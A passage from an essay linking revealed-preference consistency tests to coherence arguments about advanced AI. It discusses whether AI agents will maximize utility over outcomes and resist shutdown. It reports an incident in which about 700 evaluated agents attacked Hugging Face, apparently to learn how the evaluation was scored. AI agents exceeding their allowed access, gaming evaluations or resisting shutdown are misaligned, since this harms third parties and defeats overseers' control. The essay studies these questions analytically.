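GARP holds, because (10, 11) was far too expensive on the first occasion. One utility function that rationalizes both purchases is min(4a + 2b − 10, a + 2b − 2). But someone who maximizes expected utility must have one set of probabilities for the states and one utility function for money, and the two purchases imply conflicting probabilities. On the first occasion, the buyer could have swapped the payoffs and bought (1, 2) for 4 instead of 5. Paying extra to get the larger payoff in state one makes sense only if state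 one is more likely. On the second occasion, (11, 10) would have cost 31 instead of 32, so state two must be more likely.

If the utility function is concave, we can also put limits on the odds. For the same 5, the buyer could have had (1.9, 1.2), giving up 0.1 in state one to gain 0.2 in state two. Because the payoff in state two was smaller, each extra bit of money there would have added at least as much utility as in state one. The buyer would therefore refuse only if the odds on state one were at least 2 to 1. By the same reasoning, the buyer would turn down (10.2, 10.9) on the second occasion only if the odds on state one were at most 1 to 2.

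Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. At an optimal purchase, the probability of each state times the marginal utility of its payoff equals the state's price times a number λ, which is the same for both states. Let μ1 and μ2 be the probabilities and u′ the marginal utility of money. Data set D then requires

μ1 u′(2) = 2λ1 and μ2 u′(1) = λ1 for the first purchase

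μ1 u′(10) = λ2 and μ2 u′(11) = 2λ2 for the second

Dividing the first equation by the second, and the fourth by the third, and multiplying the results, we get

u′(2)/u′(1) × u′(11)/u′(10) = 2 × 2 = 4

The probabilities and the λs have canceled out. For a concave function, marginal utility never rises as the payoff increases, so neither ratio on the left can exceed 1. Their product therefore cannot be 4.

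The axiom covers every combination of payoffs for which the unknowns cancel in this way. It applies to any list of pairs of a larger and a smaller payoff from the record, provided that each state appears equally often among the larger and the smaller payoffs, and that each purchase does too. For any such list, the ratios of the larger payoff's price to the smaller payoff's price must have a product of at most 1. Echenique and Saito prove that a finite record satisfies this axiom exactly when some probabilities and some increasing, concave utility function for money rationalize it. They liken their proof to Afriat's, although their inequalities are not linear at first. They also give an efficient procedure for checking the axiom.

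Assuming concavity restricts behavior here, whereas in Afriat's theorem it adds no restriction. The conclusion about data set D does not depend on concavity, though, because the argument about swapping the payoffs works for any increasing utility function.

A finer description of the options can also rationalize D. Suppose money is worth different amounts in different states, perhaps because state one is a flood and the buyer needs the first 5 units for repairs. If each of those 5 units adds 2 to expected utility and each further unit in state one adds 1/2, while each unit in state two adds 1, both purchases are optimal. Echenique and Saito show that this weaker theory, called state-dependent utility, is still testable, because money in a given state remains the same good from one purchase to the next.

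Real people produce records like D. *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, by Echenique, Imai and Saito, reports experiments in which most participants made choices that some utility function could explain. They also responded to price changes in the direction expected utility theory predicts, but not strongly enough to be consistent with it.

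## What this means for coherence arguments about AI agents

Coherence arguments try to predict how advanced AI will behave from a requirement of consistency. They hold that an agent which cannot be described as maximizing expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Paying for a series of trades that ends where it began is the usual example. Spelled out in full, the argument that runs from consistency to danger has six steps:

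1. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
2. An agent that cannot be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will behave like expected utility maximizers.
4. The utility they maximize will depend on outcomes, such as the state of the world at some later time.
5. Agents that are good at maximizing such a utility function will steer the world toward particular outcomes, and will gather resources and resist shutdown because this helps with almost any goal.
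6. Their goals will differ at least slightly from ours, so they will be dangerous.

Only step 4 requires utility to be about outcomes, and it does not follow from the first three steps. Shah's utility function over histories fits any policy, so even a robot that only twitches satisfies step 3. Wentworth's theorem restricts behavior, but it assumes step 4.

The argument for step 1 is that if people could spot an inconsistency that left a much smarter agent worse off, the agent could spot it too, and would fix it if the fix was worth the trouble. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* accepts this and objects to later steps. Even step 6 depends on step 4. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. This small error does not lead to catastrophe. Small errors are frightening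 when they concern a broad aim that an agent pursues across many situations.

Step 5, known as instrumental convergence, has its own critics. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the concept is too unclear to have made real predictions, and that armchair forecasts of this kind have a poor record. This objection would apply even if the first four steps were sound.

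### Whether training supplies the missing step

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did much to spread coherence arguments, replied under Shah's post. He imagined someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. A trader can make all three swaps with this person, who ends up with the original fruit and three cents less. One can always rationalize the behavior by supposing that the person wanted exactly that history of trades. Yudkowsky answered that training would not leave such a preference in place. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, and if the score depends on later outcomes, a strategy of trading in circles earns less. He thought evolution had done the same to animals.

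Yudkowsky's example was the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents joined in, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too disorganized to carry out the attack.

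Another commenter replied that this is a good argument for step 4, but a separate one. It rests on a prediction about how developers will train their models, which does not follow from the mathematics of coherence. The commenter did expect future powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but no theorem proves that it will, and this may matter to anyone trying to design a safer system. A third participant objected to the terminology, saying that "coherence arguments" had always been a loose name for a family that includes arguments like Yudkowsky's.

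There was also disagreement about whether selection favors consistent agents. Suppose students run a mock stock market in a classroom, and they don't care about making money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. Easy profits would go untaken, and nothing in the theory of coherence implies otherwise. The reply was that such students soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade consistently. This works if someone in the classroom wants the money, but whether AI agents care about outcomes is the point in dispute.

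Training on outcomes fixes which options count as the same, as the price data do in Afriat's theorem. A grader that scores only the final result gives the same score to any two routes that lead there, so finer distinctions between histories don't affect the score. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to expect more outcome-directed behavior from models trained this way. It is weaker as a guarantee, because training only removes preferences that lower the score during training. A model that pursues good results everywhere could earn the same scores as one that pursues them only in situations resembling its training tasks.

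Shah thought people probably would build goal-directed AI, but that the reasons to expect this had to come from facts about people and training.

### Pressure on incoherent agents

A different defense of the argument does not rely on logical necessity. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that coherence can matter by making some behaviors more likely than others, even if it rules none out. This is possible because an agent whose internal preferences conflict has a reason to change, even when its behavior fits some utility function and so looks coherent from outside.

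Her example is an assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to get morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the morning classes. This is not a mistake if the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and keep their money, and weighs these goals inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. Pressure to fix this might come from the assistant itself, its makers, or competition with better assistants.

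Grace expects an agent that makes its preferences coherent to resemble its old self. If it used to value a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls, it will more likely settle on twelve than start to value one exact sequence of red and blue. It will also waste less effort working against itself, like a company that stops switching between chief executives with opposite plans. So becoming coherent should usually make an agent more goal-directed, and seldom turn it into a robot that only twitches.

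Nobody knows how strong this pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and an agent without anything like preferences may be under no such pressure. An agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays is still coherent, although its owner may well want to change it.

In the discussion that followed, Shah and Grace largely agreed. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, where some drive toward outcomes affects some decisions, from strongly having them, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence can help move an agent from weak goals to strong ones. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He mentioned expert systems and GPT-3 as cases where it was at best questionable whether the system cared about anything.

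Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had a more basic complaint. He thought that nobody knew what Grace's claim meant, not that it was false. The claim requires preferences that exist inside the agent, separately from its behavior, but when Grace tried to say what those are, she described tendencies to act. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die from too much damage, but a doctor trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that good triage requires something like health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that such a score might help a doctor set priorities, but he worried about people using utilities to reason about the design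 of an AI's mind.

Ngo's objection does not apply to Afriat's theorem, which defines preference by choice and assumes nothing about what happens inside the shopper. But the objection does limit how much the theorem can help Grace. With purchases, we can work out what the shopper gave up from prices and quantities. In the gym example, somebody first has to decide whether "agreeing to an upgrade" is one of the things the assistant might want.

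### Agents that do not rank everything

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that step 2, which authors had often presented as a theorem, is not stated by any of the theorems they cited. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that are sure to lose money, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

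Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences has no ranking for some pairs of options. This differs from indifference, which a small improvement to one option is enough to break. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

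Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and does not rank B against either. If it holds A and someone offers B in exchange, it may accept, since it does not prefer A to B. If someone then offers A-minus for B, it may accept again, and it will have lost a dollar and gained nothing.

Thornley's agent can avoid ending up with A-minus by following a policy of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A-minus and keeps B, which it is free to do because it does not prefer A-minus to B. Thornley showed that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead. Such an agent gives up A only if a later option is no worse than A. The policy could then make it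 pass over a better option for a poorer one only if the better option were worse than A. But by transitivity the poorer option would also be worse than A, so the policy would rule out both.

Shah replied that informal statements of theorems rarely list every assumption, and that one can prove a modest coherence theorem. If the price an agent will pay to move from one situation to another depends only on those two situations, and nobody can pump money out of the agent, then its preferences contain no cycle. Thornley agreed, but a ranking without cycles can still leave some pairs of options unranked.

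Afriat needed only the absence of cycles, because he wanted a utility function that fits the choices and did not ask whether the shopper had ranked every bundle. Choices from budgets cannot show whether the shopper had. A shopper who bought (4, 2) one week and (2, 4) the next may have liked the two bundles equally or may have had no view about how they compare, and the choices satisfy GARP in both cases.

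A missing preference can also look like an inconsistency. Suppose a shopper prefers one bundle to another only if it has more of some good and no less of any other, and has no ranking otherwise. This shopper could produce data set B, because on neither occasion could they afford a bundle they preferred to the one they bought. The data still violate GARP, because the test assumes the shopper considers each bundle they bought at least as good as every other bundle they could afford.

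Gaps like these can be expensive. The shopper in data set B buys five units of each good in total. If the shopper can store the goods and cares only about the total, that is a loss, because a shopper who valued every unit equally would have spent 9 on the cheaper good each time and bought nine of each.

*Why Not Subagents?* turns this kind of loss into a general reply to the view that incomplete preferences are harmless. Agents with gaps, it argues, have a reason to commit themselves in advance to a more complete ranking. The example is two people who share a pizza and must both agree before they swap it for another. They value three of the toppings as follows:

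| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they do not rank anchovy against either. Their preferences have the same pattern as those in the egg and album example. No utility function can represent them by treating a missing preference as a tie, since anchovy would have to equal both mushroom and pepperoni, which have different utilities. When random offers arrive, John blocks a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a move from anchovy to pepperoni.

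John and David can do better by agreeing on a contract beforehand. Under the contract, John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another. If they choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before, the only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less. Moving ten percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni gives each an expected gain of 0.1. The same method works whenever one option is better than a second and a third is unranked against both, so only preferences that a utility function can represent are stable.

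The argument is informal, and *Why Not Subagents?* lists its weak points. For example, John and David must expect the same offers, and in the simplest version they ignore the future while trading, although they planned for it when they signed. The argument also establishes something different from step 2. Thornley's agent can avoid a certain loss while keeping the gaps in its preferences, whereas John and David pass up a probable gain. An agent that can foresee random offers and bind itself has an incentive to complete its preferences, but no theorem proves that it must.

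Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI that does not resist shutdown. If such an agent tends to complete its preferences, it may start to resist shutdown. Even complete preferences would support the coherence argument only up to step 3.

### Testing language models

Economists have begun to give language models the kind of test that Afriat devised for consumers. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in four domains: risk, time, gifts to others, and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997, higher than that of the human subjects. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so a near-perfect score does not require an especially capable AI. The score changed little when the researchers told the model to assume a different age or gender, but it was sensitive to how they worded the choices, which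 makes it harder to read as a fact about what the model values.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead studied preferences over states of the world. They repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers. Larger models' answers had fewer cycles, and their choices between gambles fit expected utility more closely. The paper concludes that coherent values emerge as models grow, a conclusion still disputed in 2026.

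These outcomes are closer to what step 4 needs than bundles of food are. But a model that must pick one of two answers cannot show that it lacks a preference between them. It will presumably pick each about half the time, so the fitted utilities will be nearly equal, as if it were indifferent. To distinguish a missing preference from indifference, one would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the answers shift.

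In August 2026 the economist Isaiah Andrews proposed using 1 − CCEI as a test of AI models, or as a penalty during training. A model that chose as in data set B would receive a penalty of 1/3, and one whose choices satisfied GARP would receive none. The proposal is appealing because the measure compares a model's choices only with each other, so nobody has to say which choices are correct.

The consistency score also does not distinguish good aims from bad ones, and Andrews warned that a coherent model may have terrible aims. A model that always spends its whole budget on the first good gets a perfect score whether that good is medicine or poison. If training with a penalty for inconsistency made a harmful model more consistent, it could also make the model better at causing harm. Such training would deliberately apply the pressure toward goal-directedness that Grace describes.

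A perfect score within one prompted role is also weak evidence about behavior across roles. Suppose a model has 9 to spend each time, and spends it all on the second good in one role and all on the first good in another. Each role on its own gets a CCEI of 1, however many budgets we try. But suppose the model buys (0, 4.5) at prices (1, 2) in the first role and (4.5, 0) at prices (2, 1) in the second. Each bundle would have cost only 4.5 when the model bought the other, so the CCEI of the two purchases together is 1/2.

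Whether that is a defect depends on what the roles were for. A model that shops for two customers should buy different things for each. But the coherence argument concerns an agent that wants the same outcomes whoever is prompting it. To find such an agent, a tester would have to offer the same options under many different prompts and analyze all the choices as a single record.
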